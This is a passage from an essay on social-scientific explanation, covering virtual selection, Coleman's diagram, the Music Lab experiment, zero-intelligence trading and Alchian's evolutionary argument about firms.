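Here a is the investment lost for each point of tax, in billions of pounds, and b is the number of points by which ministers cut the tax for each billion of shortfall. In the example, ab is 0.5, so the gap halves every year. If ministers instead cut the tax by a whole point for each billion of shortfall, and raise it by as much for each billion of surplus, ab is 2 and the tax swings between 30% and 10% for ever. If ab is larger than 2, the swings grow. So, as Phillips warned Watkins, a loop that pushes in the right direction may still fail to keep things stable.

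### Virtual selection

In a Stinchcombe loop, the effects of a practice keep it going. In the 1990s Philip Pettit described a weaker possibility, which he called virtual selection. Here the benefits of a practice may currently play no part in maintaining it, but would lead people to rescue it if something threatened it.

Bowling alleys often put bumpers along the lane for children. If a ball rolls straight down the middle, the throw alone explains its path. But the bumpers explain why it would have reached the pins even if the throw had been slightly crooked. Similarly, officials may run the state because it is their job, and citizens may pay taxes out of habit. The owners of large businesses need not do anything. But if tax collection began to break down, the owners might lend the government money or pay for guards. The benefits they receive from the state would then explain its resilience,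 or why it would survive such a disturbance, without explaining how it arose or what keeps it running on an ordinary day.

Elster's example of preemption has this structure. The rulers, who would have persuaded their subjects to resign themselves if necessary, are like the bumpers. Elster was right that the rulers don't explain why the subjects resigned themselves, but they do explain why the resignation would have lasted even if the subjects' mood had changed. Critch was also making a claim about resilience when he called some agent-agnostic processes robust.

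Pettit uses the same idea to combine two theories of institutions, one that treats them as rules and one that treats them as patterns sustained by self-interest. According to Hindriks's *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (2021), Pettit holds that rules explain why people's behaviour stays regular, while self-interest explains why the regularity is resilient. Hindriks argues that the available evidence does not fit this division. It is not a safe assumption in every case, since people sometimes defend a rule at their own expense because they think it is right.

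The origin of a practice also needs its own evidence. The benefits of a practice cannot explain why it first appeared, because it had none yet, but expected benefits can. According to Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, designers introduced the air-filled bicycle tyre to reduce vibration, but producers later promoted it as a way to go faster. Comfort thus explains why someone invented the tyre, and speed helps to explain why it spread.

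Marx relied on a similar distinction when he discussed an English law of 1349 that held down wages after the plague. He called the plague the law's pretext rather than its cause, because laws of this kind lasted for centuries afterwards. But the plague does help explain why the law was passed in 1349. The benefits to employers might explain why such laws lasted, if someone can show how those benefits led later parliaments to keep or renew them.

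| Claim about the state | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It benefits owners | Owners do better under it than they would under a realistic alternative |
| The benefits explain its origin | Its founders expected such benefits and acted on that expectation |
| The benefits keep it going now | Support for the state weakens when the benefits shrink, through steps that researchers can trace |
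| The benefits make it resilient | Owners rescued it from past threats, or have the motive and the means to do so |

Evidence about resilience is the hardest to collect in quiet times, because the people who would rescue an institution have no reason to act. In a case Cohen mentions, Parliament threatened to abolish the bishops of the Church of England in 1641, and many nobles and gentry rallied to defend them. Some were not very devout but doubted they could control the country without the church. Their interest explains why the bishops had powerful defenders in 1641, but not the origin of the bishops, who had been in England since about 600. Parliament still abolished them in 1646. The gentry had a motive to rescue the institution but lacked the means, and the bishops returned only after the monarchy was restored in 1660.

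## Coleman's diagram and the mechanisms of analytical sociology

Elster's complaint about missing feedback loops followed from his general view of explanation. In a 1985 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that to explain something is to provide a mechanism and show "the nuts and bolts, the cogs and wheels". By this standard, a historian who wants to explain capitalism as a result of Protestantism must show how Protestantism changed people and how their actions produced a new kind of economy.

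The sociologist James Coleman used this example in a diagram of what such an explanation should contain. He first published it in 1986, and sociologists call it Coleman's boat or Coleman's bathtub because of its shape. The psychologist David McClelland had printed a similar diagram, also about Protestantism, in 1961, but Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, finds that later users all seem to have taken the diagram from Coleman.

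### From Protestant doctrine to capitalism

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904), Weber argued that Protestantism, especially Calvinism, encouraged the growth of capitalism. Coleman points out in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) that comparing countries gives only weak evidence for this claim. There are few countries to compare, and those where capitalism grew fastest differed from the rest in many ways besides religion. Some other change could have altered both religious and economic values, as the historian R. H. Tawney and others suggested, or business life could have reshaped religion.

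Coleman therefore replaced Weber's single claim with three:

| Step | Weber's case |
|---|---|
| A social condition shapes individuals' situations | Protestant doctrine gives its adherents certain values |
| Their situations lead them to act | People with these values treat work as a duty and abandon traditional ways of doing business |
| Their actions combine into a new social fact | This behaviour helps to bring about a capitalist economy |

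In the diagram, one arrow runs straight across the top from Protestant doctrine to capitalism. The three claims form a longer route, which goes down from doctrine to individuals' values, across the bottom to their behaviour, and back up to capitalism.

Ylikoski argues that the arrow from doctrine to values is only partly causal. A community adopts Calvinism partly by its members adopting Calvinist values, so the community's adoption cannot cause those values. It may still cause later changes, such as in how the members bring up their children. He does not think this undermines the diagram, because the diagram is meant to explain behaviour and its social results, and the doctrine's influence on those is causal.

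Explaining how values lead to behaviour requires a theory of action, an account of how people's aims and beliefs lead them to act. Coleman assumed that people act purposively. For example, a Calvinist who believes that God wants diligence has an obvious reason to work hard. Coleman wanted to keep this part of the explanation simple because the other two parts were already complicated.

Coleman thought the most neglected question was how people's actions combine, and he found Weber's book "almost totally silent" on it. The book does not settle whether capitalism needed Calvinist workers, Calvinist employers or both. It also does not explain how the jobs in a capitalist firm came into being, why people took them, or what kept the arrangement going. Coleman thought Marx had come closer to answering these questions.

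Adding up individual behaviour is not enough to explain an economic outcome. Suppose a thousand Calvinist households each save an extra £10 a year. The total is £10,000, but its effect on the economy depends on where the money goes. If the households keep the coins in a chest, local shopkeepers sell £10,000 less and may dismiss their assistants. If they lend the money to a weaver who wants to build a workshop, and other people are willing to work there for wages, the result looks more like capitalism. The households have the same values and save the same amount in both cases.

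Coleman found the same gap in theories that explain revolutions by frustration. According to these theories, when conditions improve, people's hopes rise faster than they can be met, frustrated people become aggressive, and their aggression produces a revolution. But a revolution also takes organization, and without it widespread anger may lead only to quarrels.

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows how far an outcome can depart from what people want. Suppose each family is content as long as at least a third of its neighbours belong to its own group. A family with eight neighbours, three of them from its group, will stay. If one of the three leaves and someone from the other group moves in, only a quarter of its neighbours are from its group, so the family leaves too. Its departure may then cause another family to leave. The neighbourhood can end up highly segregated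 although nobody wanted segregation, and an observer who inferred the families' preferences from where they live would be wrong.

Coleman's original diagram does not show this repeated adjustment well, because it suggests that people respond once and the outcome follows. Ylikoski adds an arrow from people's behaviour back to their situations. His example is a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings that *US News* publishes. At first, most deans thought the rankings were incompetently made and harmful. But applicants found them an easy way to compare schools, and once applicants used them, employers could use them to judge graduates. A degree from a highly ranked school became more valuable, which gave the next applicants more reason to consult the rankings. Deans responded by changing how they admitted students, spent money and marketed their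 schools.

The process was agent-agnostic in one respect, since it did not require deans to believe in the rankings, though it did require applicants to pay attention to them. The loop helps explain why the deans' opinions made so little difference, which a correlation between rankings and admissions policy alone would not explain.

### Desires, beliefs, opportunities and networks

Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg popularized the diagram with a modified version in their collection *Social Mechanisms* (1998). They gave each part of the lower route its own kind of mechanism. Situational mechanisms connect social conditions to individuals, action-formation mechanisms connect individuals' situations to their actions, and transformational mechanisms turn many people's actions into a social outcome. The approach became known as analytical sociology, and Understanding Society (2011) describes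 Hedström's *Dissecting the Social* (2005) as its manifesto.

Hedström explains an action by the person's desires, beliefs and opportunities. A depositor joins a bank run because they want to keep their savings, believe that the bank will fail, and can still reach the counter before it closes. If any of these had been different, they might have stayed at home. People can also influence one another through these three factors. A queue outside makes passers-by believe that the bank is in trouble. Each withdrawal also leaves less cash for everyone else, which reduces their opportunity to withdraw, whatever they believe.

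Who influences whom depends on the network of relations between people. Suppose that two villages have five depositors each, and that each depositor will withdraw their money if anyone they know has done so. The depositors in each village all know one another but know nobody in the other village. If one depositor panics and withdraws, the other four in that village follow, and the run stops there. If a single friendship connected the villages, all ten would withdraw. The depositors' desires and their readiness to believe a rumour are the same in both cases, so a survey of their attitudes would not explain why one run was twice as large.

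Sociologists have not settled on a definition of "mechanism". *Deconstructing Explanation by Mechanism* cites three reviews, which list 24, 14 and nine definitions. Ylikoski, in *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms* (2012), doubts that this matters much, because different sciences study very different things. He thinks a mechanism need only produce a particular effect through parts whose properties and relations a researcher can describe. This is reasonable, but it means that calling something a mechanism does little to show that anyone has explained how it works.

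Analytical sociology is a weaker form of individualism than Watkins's because it does not require a deduction. Analytical sociologists can start from a social fact, such as a church's doctrine, describe people as pastors or employers, and trace how their actions led to the outcome. Some of them call this structural individualism, because people's positions and relations are part of the explanation. Understanding Society's *Causal pathways through Coleman's boat* (2012) reports Lars Udehn's view that Coleman had already departed from strict individualism. Coleman accepted that organizations affect behaviour through the positions in them, and that institutions shape people's values before they act.

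Game theory, which people often cite as individualism in practice, works in a similar way. Ylikoski observes that its players are usually simple, rational and not very interesting as people. Economists typically change the rules of the game and work out how the players' choices and the outcome change. The rules often represent institutions, so much of the explanation is institutional. Structural individualists admit this, which answers Lukes's complaint about hidden social facts, but it leaves little disagreement between them and moderate holists.

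Coleman thought an explanation was good enough if it helped someone to intervene successfully, even if it did not reach the level of individuals. He expected this usually to require looking below the system as a whole, because officials and citizens carry out any policy and can change its effects. But he conceded that large-scale indicators sometimes predict better. For example, a forecaster may predict the next few hours of weather better by looking at conditions nearby than by modelling every air mass.

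### The Music Lab experiment

Historians cannot rerun the Reformation to see whether capitalism would follow again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) reran a much smaller social process. On their website, Music Lab, visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars, and download the ones they liked. The two experiments drew 14,341 participants, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers.

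The researchers assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. In one group, which received a fifth of the visitors, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In each of the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, people also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads and received about 700 people. The worlds had the same songs, the same rules and very similar populations, but each developed its own history of downloads.

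In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, each world listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) report that about 20% of people who could see the downloads in the first experiment listened to the current leader, compared with about 7% for a song of average popularity. In the second experiment, the figures were almost 50% and about 5%.

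Seeing the downloads made success more unequal. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the group that could not see the downloads. Every world in the second experiment was also more unequal than any in the first, with coefficients from 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.28 to 0.42.

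It also made success less predictable. Each song's share of downloads differed more between pairs of worlds than between random halves of the group that could not see download counts. Songs that were popular in that group rarely did badly elsewhere, and unpopular ones rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. According to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, one song came first in one world and fortieth in another. Watts attributes such differences largely to a few early downloads, which made a song look popular and so attracted more listeners.

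Showing visitors the download counts made success more unequal in all sixteen worlds, whichever visitors happened to arrive there, so a structural explanation of the inequality works well. But the songs, the rules and the general tastes of the population did not determine which song came first. If a few early visitors had chosen differently, another song might have won. Someone who studied only one world could easily have invented a convincing story about why its most popular song was bound to succeed.

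Salganik and Watts then changed the participants, recruiting 2,930 new people for a third experiment that used the ranked list from the second. The new participants were older and more international, and more of them were men. They also liked different songs and gave lower ratings on average. Even so, inequality in their two worlds was similar to that in the second experiment.

| Comparison | Inequality | Correlation between songs' average ranks |
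|---|---|---|
| Similar people, popularity more prominent (first and second experiments) | Gini coefficient rose from about 0.34 to about 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Different people, same display (second and third experiments) | Similar | 0.52 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the average ranks matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Changing the display altered how unequal success was but hardly affected which songs tended to do well. Changing the people hardly affected the inequality but altered which songs tended to do well. For example, an acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the second experiment, but fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third.

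Inequality on this website was therefore agent-agnostic across quite different audiences, but which songs became hits was not. The comparisons are imperfect. Women made up 36% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second, although the researchers did not think this affected the results much, and two worlds is a small sample. Success also seemed more predictable in the third experiment than in the second. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because participants who could see the downloads listened to about seven songs each instead of three or four, so they were less likely to miss good songs.

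Salganik and Watts (2008) tested the feedback loop directly in another experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They showed some of their 12,207 participants false download counts that made the least popular songs look like the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs tended to recover, so the loop did not simply preserve the order it started with. The original researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and reviews, but their experiment cannot show how much stronger.

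### Does every mechanism have to reach individuals?

Several holists think that Elster's demand for "cogs and wheels" has no natural stopping point, since people's beliefs and actions depend on smaller mechanisms too. If a causal claim explains nothing until someone supplies the mechanism behind it, no sociological explanation will be complete until its mechanisms have been traced down to physics.

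Ylikoski replies that this confuses the requirement that what we cite in an explanation be true with a requirement that we explain it too. Each science takes for granted some things that another science studies, and social scientists can usually leave it to psychologists to explain how people form intentions. This answers the regress objection, but it also weakens the case for always taking explanations down to the level of individuals. If sociologists may stop at individuals because that is detailed enough for their purposes, they may sometimes stop earlier for the same reason.

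Kincaid objects that people give good explanations without mechanisms all the time. "A ball hit it" is a good answer to why a window is broken, even from someone who knows nothing about how glass cracks. Some defenders of mechanisms therefore make a weaker claim, that an explanation without one is real but incomplete. We have seen many things hit many windows, and can easily throw another ball, whereas the evidence for a link between Protestantism and capitalism comes from a few countries with complicated histories. Ylikoski thinks people often confuse a mechanism's value as part of an explanation with its value as evidence that a causal claim is true. The broken window is a counterexample only to the demand that every explanation include a mechanism, not to the use of mechanisms as evidence.

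Even a detailed account of a mechanism need not mention individual people. Renate Mayntz and Tuukka Kaidesoja, among others, have argued that the parts of a social mechanism can be smaller social units, such as firms or government departments. Suppose a central bank raises its interest rate. Commercial banks then charge more for loans, so construction companies borrow less and build fewer houses. This account gives the steps between monetary policy and housing, but all its actors are organizations.

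Coleman could accept organizations as actors. One of his examples of a social system was the board game Diplomacy, in which each player represents a European power in 1914. Ylikoski suggests that individualists tolerate firms and states as actors because they assume that someone could explain how these work in terms of people. That assumption is safe enough for a bank that raises its rates when its costs rise, but less safe for a government whose ministers are fighting each other, and Coleman noted that researchers sometimes need to explain why an organization acts coherently at all. The need for individuals in an explanation therefore seems to depend on whether differences between the people inside an organization would change what it does.

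Economists who want a general explanation of inflation may also leave individuals out because, as Reiss argues, more money can raise prices through many kinds of behaviour. The weakness of this strategy is that general tendencies sometimes fail, and it is hard to say when without knowing how they work. Between August 2008 and August 2014, the Federal Reserve more than quadrupled the American monetary base, which consists of currency and the reserves that banks hold at the Fed. Yet consumer prices rose by less than 2% a year on average, in large part because banks kept most of the new money as reserves. Understanding this requires looking at what banks did, though probably not at what each banker was thinking.

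### The dispute over levels

In 2011, the sociologists Ronald Jepperson and John Meyer argued that Coleman's treatment of Weber left out causal routes through organizations and institutions. For instance, Protestantism might have helped capitalism by changing how churches and states supervised people, even if few Calvinists became more enterprising. Peter Abell, Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss replied in *Microfoundations of Social Theory* that Jepperson and Meyer had misunderstood individualism, which does not ignore complex social phenomena. They argued that a theorist still has to specify who the actors are, how they act and how their actions combine.

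They also stressed self-selection, which accounts of institutions can easily miss. If officials in a Calvinist state were unusually honest, the state may have made them honest, or honest people may have been more likely to apply. These explanations differ on what would happen if another country copied the institution, and only information about the people can distinguish them.

Jepperson and Meyer seem right that Coleman considered too few routes from Protestantism to capitalism. But their objection does not count against the diagram, which can include churches and states as actors. Ylikoski makes a similar point when he denies that the diagram is an argument for methodological individualism. Jepperson and Meyer were not persuaded. In *Reflections on Part III* (2021), they still complained that social scientists were dogmatically attached to one level of analysis or another.

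Others doubt that "levels" is the right word. In *The Coleman Bathtub* (Organizations and Markets, 2008), Foss was tempted to say that there are no levels, "just interacting social actors". *Limits to Levels in the Methodological Individualism-Holism Debate* (Zahle 2021) argues that individualists' common explanations already span several levels, so the dispute cannot be about which level is the right one. Ylikoski prefers to think of micro and macro as a difference of scale, so that a friendship is large compared with one person's thoughts but small compared with a city.

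This question also arises in business schools. Whittington (2025), in *Tall or flat*, reports that the diagram has become influential in research on strategy, organizations and entrepreneurship, and contrasts its tall structure with a flat one based on practices, or shared ways of doing things. A company's annual budget round is one such practice. It exists only in what managers do, but new managers learn it from old ones, so it can outlast everyone who started it. An individualist can accept this and still ask why managers keep the practice going.

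Martínez-Peña and Ylikoski (2024), in *Coupling social and ecological mechanisms with the Coleman boat*, extend the diagram in another direction, to systems that include nature. In a fishery, for example, each crew catches as much as it can, the stock of fish shrinks, and every crew has fewer opportunities the next season. The explanation includes the crews' decisions, as Elster wanted. But whether the fishery recovers also depends on how quickly the fish breed, which even a complete account of the crews would leave out.

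## Constraint and selection: outcomes that do not depend on agents' reasons

Elster and Coleman wanted to explain outcomes through people's reasons for acting. But economists have described two ways a structure can lead very different agents to the same outcome, whatever their reasons. One is constraint, which leaves people so few options that how they choose hardly matters. The other is selection, where people can choose freely but only those whose choices are profitable can continue.

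### Random shoppers

The law of demand holds that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Textbooks usually derive it from the assumption that consumers pick the best combination of goods they can afford. The economist Gary Becker showed in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that consumers who choose at random obey it too, at least on average.

Suppose many consumers each have £100 to spend on bread and cheese, which both cost £1 a unit. Each consumer can buy any combination from 100 units of cheese and no bread to 100 units of bread and no cheese, a set economists call the budget line. If each consumer picks a point on the line at random, with every point equally likely, they buy 50 units of bread on average.

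Now the price of bread doubles. This makes bread more expensive relative to cheese, but it also makes the consumers poorer. To separate the two effects, suppose each consumer's income rises to £150, just enough to buy the old average of 50 units of each at the new prices. A consumer who spends everything on bread now gets 75 units. Every quantity from 0 to 75 is equally likely, so average bread consumption falls to 37.5 units. Without the extra £50, it would have fallen to 25.

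Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the points on the line need not be equally likely. If consumers spend an average share a of their income M on a good with price p, then:

average purchases = aM/p

When a is one half, this gives Becker's 50 and 37.5. If consumers spend a fifth of their income on bread, they buy 20 units at first. After the price doubles, they need £120 to afford the old average bundle, and they buy 12. In general, doubling the price and compensating consumers this way multiplies their average purchases by (1 + a)/2, which is less than 1 unless they spend all their income on bread.

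The derivation assumes that a stays the same when the price changes. If people thought expensive bread was more prestigious and began to spend 80% of their income on it, they would buy 60 units, more than before. So Becker's result holds for consumers with almost any reasons, or none, as long as they don't spend a much larger share of their income on a good when its price rises.

The result is also a poor guide to what any one person will do. If each consumer chooses afresh after the price change, 37.5% of them will buy more bread than before. But with ten thousand consumers, these differences almost cancel out, and the average will nearly always be within one unit of 37.5. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, quotes Becker's conclusion that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational".

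Economists sometimes defend rational choice theory by saying that people behave as if they were maximizing something, even if they aren't. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* judges this defence weak. Becker's own model gives a good reason to agree, since a downward-sloping demand curve fits random consumers about as well as rational ones. Evidence that people maximize therefore has to come from something other than the curve's slope.

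Becker's shoppers respond to prices but do not set them. According to Econlib, the economist Israel Kirzner replied in 1962 that a market cannot reach equilibrium if everyone accepts the going price, and that at least some people must act purposefully. Three decades later, two accounting researchers tested how much purposeful action a market needs to reach equilibrium.

### Random traders

Many people blamed the 1987 stock market crash on automated trading programs. Shyam Sunder doubted this and set up a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Students first traded with each other by keyboard, then wrote programs to trade for them. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the students asked for a program of his to compete against. He and Dan Gode wrote one with a single line of code that chose its prices at random.

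The market was a double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time. A trade takes place when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. The experimenters gave each buyer a private value for each unit and each seller a private cost. A buyer who paid £60 for a unit with a value of £80 would gain £20, and the seller would gain £60 minus the unit's cost.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest total they could have achieved. In an example from Tubaro, five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible total is 15, reached when the first three buyers trade with the three sellers whose costs are lowest. If instead the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses, but each pair gains only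 1. The total is then 5, and efficiency is 33%.

Their 1993 paper, *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared three kinds of trader in the same auction. Human traders, mostly business students, did as they liked. Unconstrained random traders named any price up to 200, so a buyer might pay 150 for something worth 60. The remaining random traders could not make a loss. Each of these buyers bid a random amount between zero and their value, and each seller asked a random amount between their cost and 200. Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the average results:

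| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Human | 97.6% |
| Random, barred from losses | 98.7% |
| Random, unconstrained | 78.3% |

Gode and Sunder spent months looking for bugs in their software. They found and corrected many, but the result did not change. They concluded that the auction itself produces most of the efficiency, and that human motives and intelligence matter little by comparison.

A simpler market shows how rules can do this. Suppose a seller has one unit that cost nothing. One buyer values it at £1, and a large crowd of other buyers each value it at £b, which is less than £1. Every buyer bids a random amount up to their own value, and the highest bidder gets the unit. In a large crowd, somebody will bid almost exactly £b. The first buyer bids less than this with probability b, and the unit then goes to someone who values it at £(1 − b) less. The expected loss is therefore:

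b(1 − b)

The expected loss is never more than 25p, which it reaches when b is 0.5. If the crowd values the unit at 10p, losing it to them would waste 90p, but that happens only a tenth of the time. If they value it at 90p, it happens nine times in ten but wastes 10p. So the rule that the highest bid wins guarantees an expected efficiency of at least 75%, although no bidder is trying to achieve it. Sunder notes that without any price system, efficiency could fall to almost zero. Letting sellers post asks as well raises the minimum to 81%.

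### Whose constraint is it?

Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses "market discipline", reasoning that an exchange cannot let people make trades they are unable to pay for. Gjerstad and Shachat object in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that this describes a different rule. Someone with £100 who thinks a chair is worth £30 can afford to bid £90. An auctioneer has a reason to stop them at £100, but has no reason to stop them at £30 and cannot know that the chair is worth £30 to them, so only the buyer can apply the lower limit.

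This objection seems right. Both groups of random traders used the same auction, but only the traders who never made a loss did as well as people. The 20-point difference between the groups therefore comes from their behaviour, not the auction's rules. Tubaro finds another trace of rationality in the design, which made traders buy their most valuable unit first and sell their cheapest unit first. A sensible person would do this, but double auctions don't require it.

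Sunder now describes avoiding losses as at best an extremely weak form of the pursuit of self-interest. The random traders had no memory, learned nothing and never tried to get a better price. High efficiency in this auction is therefore realization-robust across people and random traders, as long as the random traders avoid losses.

Efficiency also depends on traders having many chances to bid. A single random bid from a buyer with a value of 1 will meet a single random ask from a seller with a cost of 0 only half the time, so much of the possible gain would be lost if the auction ended there. Gode and Sunder's traders could keep drawing new prices until they found a partner. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes these redraws and finds that avoiding losses is not enough for efficiency without them. Learning, which made little difference before, then helps a great deal.

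### Prices are less robust than efficiency

Gode and Sunder also reported that prices in the market with loss-avoiding random traders moved towards equilibrium, the price at which buyers want as many units as sellers want to sell. This happened because buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade first. Those who remain have a narrower range of prices they can agree on, so prices vary less as the trading period goes on.

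This result depends heavily on the shapes of supply and demand. Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that when supply and demand are not symmetric, random traders' average prices can be far from equilibrium. Of the four shapes Duffy describes from their work, prices converged in only one, the kind Gode and Sunder had used.

To see why, suppose twenty sellers each have one unit with a cost of £50, and ten buyers each value a unit at £100. Because sellers outnumber buyers, competition should push the price down to £50. But sellers who ask random prices while avoiding losses never ask for less than £50 and usually ask for more, so no trade takes place below £50 and the average price must be higher. In a symmetric market, trades above and below the equilibrium price tend to balance, so the average is close to equilibrium even though no trader is aiming for it.

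Cliff and Bruten then designed slightly more intelligent traders, which had a target profit margin and adjusted it in response to recent bids, asks and trades. A seller, for example, would lower its margin when others traded at lower prices. The results were much closer to the human data.

Gjerstad and Shachat argue that prices did not converge even in Gode and Sunder's original market. The range narrows during each period, but it widens again when the next period begins, because random traders remember nothing. In their simulations, the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.74 for traders with some simple learning, compared with 1.70 for people.

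Random traders also perform poorly in more complicated markets. Duffy describes an experiment by Paul Brewer and colleagues, who replaced each unit as soon as it was traded, so the range of possible prices never narrowed. Prices among random traders showed no tendency to settle, but people had no difficulty reaching an equilibrium. In another experiment, sellers paid a large cost only if they decided to trade, and had to guess how many others would do the same. People did worse than usual in this market, and random traders did much worse than people.

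So the same auction can determine one outcome across very different agents but not another. It also does not determine how the traders divide their gains. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that profits in the human markets tended to move slightly closer to their equilibrium levels from one day to the next, while profits in the markets with random traders did not.

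*The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) tests a model with random orders on data from the London Stock Exchange. The model accounted for most of the variation between stocks in the gap between the best buying and selling prices. But it takes as given how often people place and cancel orders, and traders' reasons may well influence those rates. The result shows that the exchange's rules matter a great deal for a given flow of orders, but it does not show that the flow would be the same whoever was trading.

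A random trader in a market of other random traders could also make more money with a different strategy. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman found such strategies using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. If traders who make more money also come to do more of the trading, the random ones will gradually have less effect on the market, even if none of them ever changes strategy.

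### Alchian's travellers

The economist Armen Alchian had built a general argument on this idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Surveys had found that business managers seldom made the calculations that economists ascribed to them. Alchian thought that under uncertainty they could not simply maximize profit anyway, because each decision has a range of possible results. A firm's survival depends on whether it actually makes a profit, which it may do through skill or luck.

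Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by car and choose their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows this can predict that soon only the travellers on that road will still be moving. They may look far-sighted, but they were only lucky. If the petrol stations then move to another road, some of the travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed their route.

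The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose bakers open two kinds of bakery and choose between them on a whim. A hand bakery employs eight people and has other costs of £200 a day. A machine bakery employs four people and has other costs of £700 a day. Both sell the same amount of bread.

| Daily wage | Cost of a hand bakery | Cost of a machine bakery | Takings | Which survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
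| £100 | £1,000 | £1,100 | £1,050 | Hand |
| £150 | £1,400 | £1,300 | £1,350 | Machine |

When the wage rises from £100 to £150, bread becomes more expensive and takings rise to £1,350. The hand bakeries lose £50 a day and eventually close, while new machine bakeries make a profit and stay open. The typical bakery ends up with half as many workers, as economic theory predicts, although no baker has tried to save on labour.

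This explanation has the feedback loop that Elster found missing from many functional explanations. A profitable method brings in money, which lets the firm keep using the method.

The blog Fresh Economic Thinking applies the argument to property developers, arguing that what a developer wants doesn't matter because trial and error leaves only the investments that make money. But an owner with no debts and low taxes can leave a site empty for twenty years without going bankrupt, so what the owner wants may matter quite a lot.

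### Satz and Ferejohn on rational choice

If Alchian is right, economists can predict what firms do without knowing what their managers think. In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued more broadly that rational choice theory explains best where the environment constrains people most, which is where they have the least real choice.

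They pointed out that the theory works better for firms than for consumers. A firm in a competitive industry that pays twice as much as it should for flour will soon close, but a shopper who buys a breakfast cereal they dislike can keep shopping. Similarly, a political party that ignores what voters want will tend to lose elections, whereas almost nothing happens to a voter who votes carelessly. The theory predicts the behaviour of parties better than that of voters, although voters are people with beliefs and desires and parties are not.

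This result is awkward for individualists who, like Popper, take economics as their model. If Satz and Ferejohn are right, many successful economic explanations depend on the situation and hardly at all on the psychology of the people in it. A firm's "preference" for profit may be only a convenient way of describing which firms stay in business.

Their view needs an independent measure of how constraining an environment is. Otherwise it would be too easy to call an environment constraining whenever rational choice theory happened to predict well there. For firms, the measure could be how many competitors they have, or how quickly those that lose money close. Consumers are also constrained to some extent, as Becker's result illustrates, because even careless shoppers have a limited amount to spend. But that limit only makes their average purchases predictable, whereas competition can make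 a single firm's behaviour predictable.

### When constraint and selection fail

Constraint cannot explain people's choices where it leaves slack, or room to choose differently. A budget of £150 allows any purchase from 0 to 75 units of bread, so we can't infer from it how much a particular household buys. Credit creates more slack. If people who love bread can borrow to keep buying as much as before, a price rise may have little effect on demand until their lenders stop lending.

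Market power also creates slack. Suppose the only ferry company on an island makes £1 million a year more than it needs to stay in business. The owner could raise fares further, cut them, or spend £900,000 a year employing relatives who do no work, and the ferry would still run. So to explain what the company does, we would have to know what kind of person the owner is.

Unprofitable firms may also take a long time to close. Suppose another ferry company bought a ship that now earns £1.5 million a year in fares and costs £1 million a year to run. Replacing the ship would cost another £1 million a year, so nobody who knew these figures would start such a business. But the existing company does better by sailing than by stopping, since its fares exceed its running costs by £500,000 a year. It can carry on until the ship wears out, perhaps thirty years later.

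Alchian expected firms to imitate successful rivals, which could make selection work faster. But imitation helps only if firms copy what made their rivals successful. Suppose 1,024 firms each bet all their capital on a coin toss once a year, either doubling it or losing it all. After five years about 32 firms will remain, each with 32 times its original capital. A business writer who interviews the survivors will find that all of them took enormous risks, and might recommend doing the same. But anyone who follows that advice for five years has a 97% chance of ruin. Cohen's historians, who arrive after nine of the ten communities have perished, could make a similar mistake.

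A less obvious failure involves missing markets. In work presented most fully in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that in complete markets, where people can trade on every possible future event, investors with more accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth if everyone is equally patient. Someone who overestimates the chance of a drought, for example, will buy too much drought insurance from people who know better and lose money to them year after year.

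In incomplete markets, some of these trades are impossible, so people may never lose their wealth through their mistakes. Blume and Easley showed that investors with inaccurate beliefs can then survive, and can even drive out those with accurate ones. For example, investors who are too optimistic about future returns may save more as a result. Suppose an accurate investor earns 10% a year on their wealth and saves 20% of this, so their wealth grows by 2% a year. An optimist who chooses worse investments earns only 8% but saves 30% of it, so their wealth grows by 2.4% a year and in the long run they will own almost all the wealth.

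### How fast selection works

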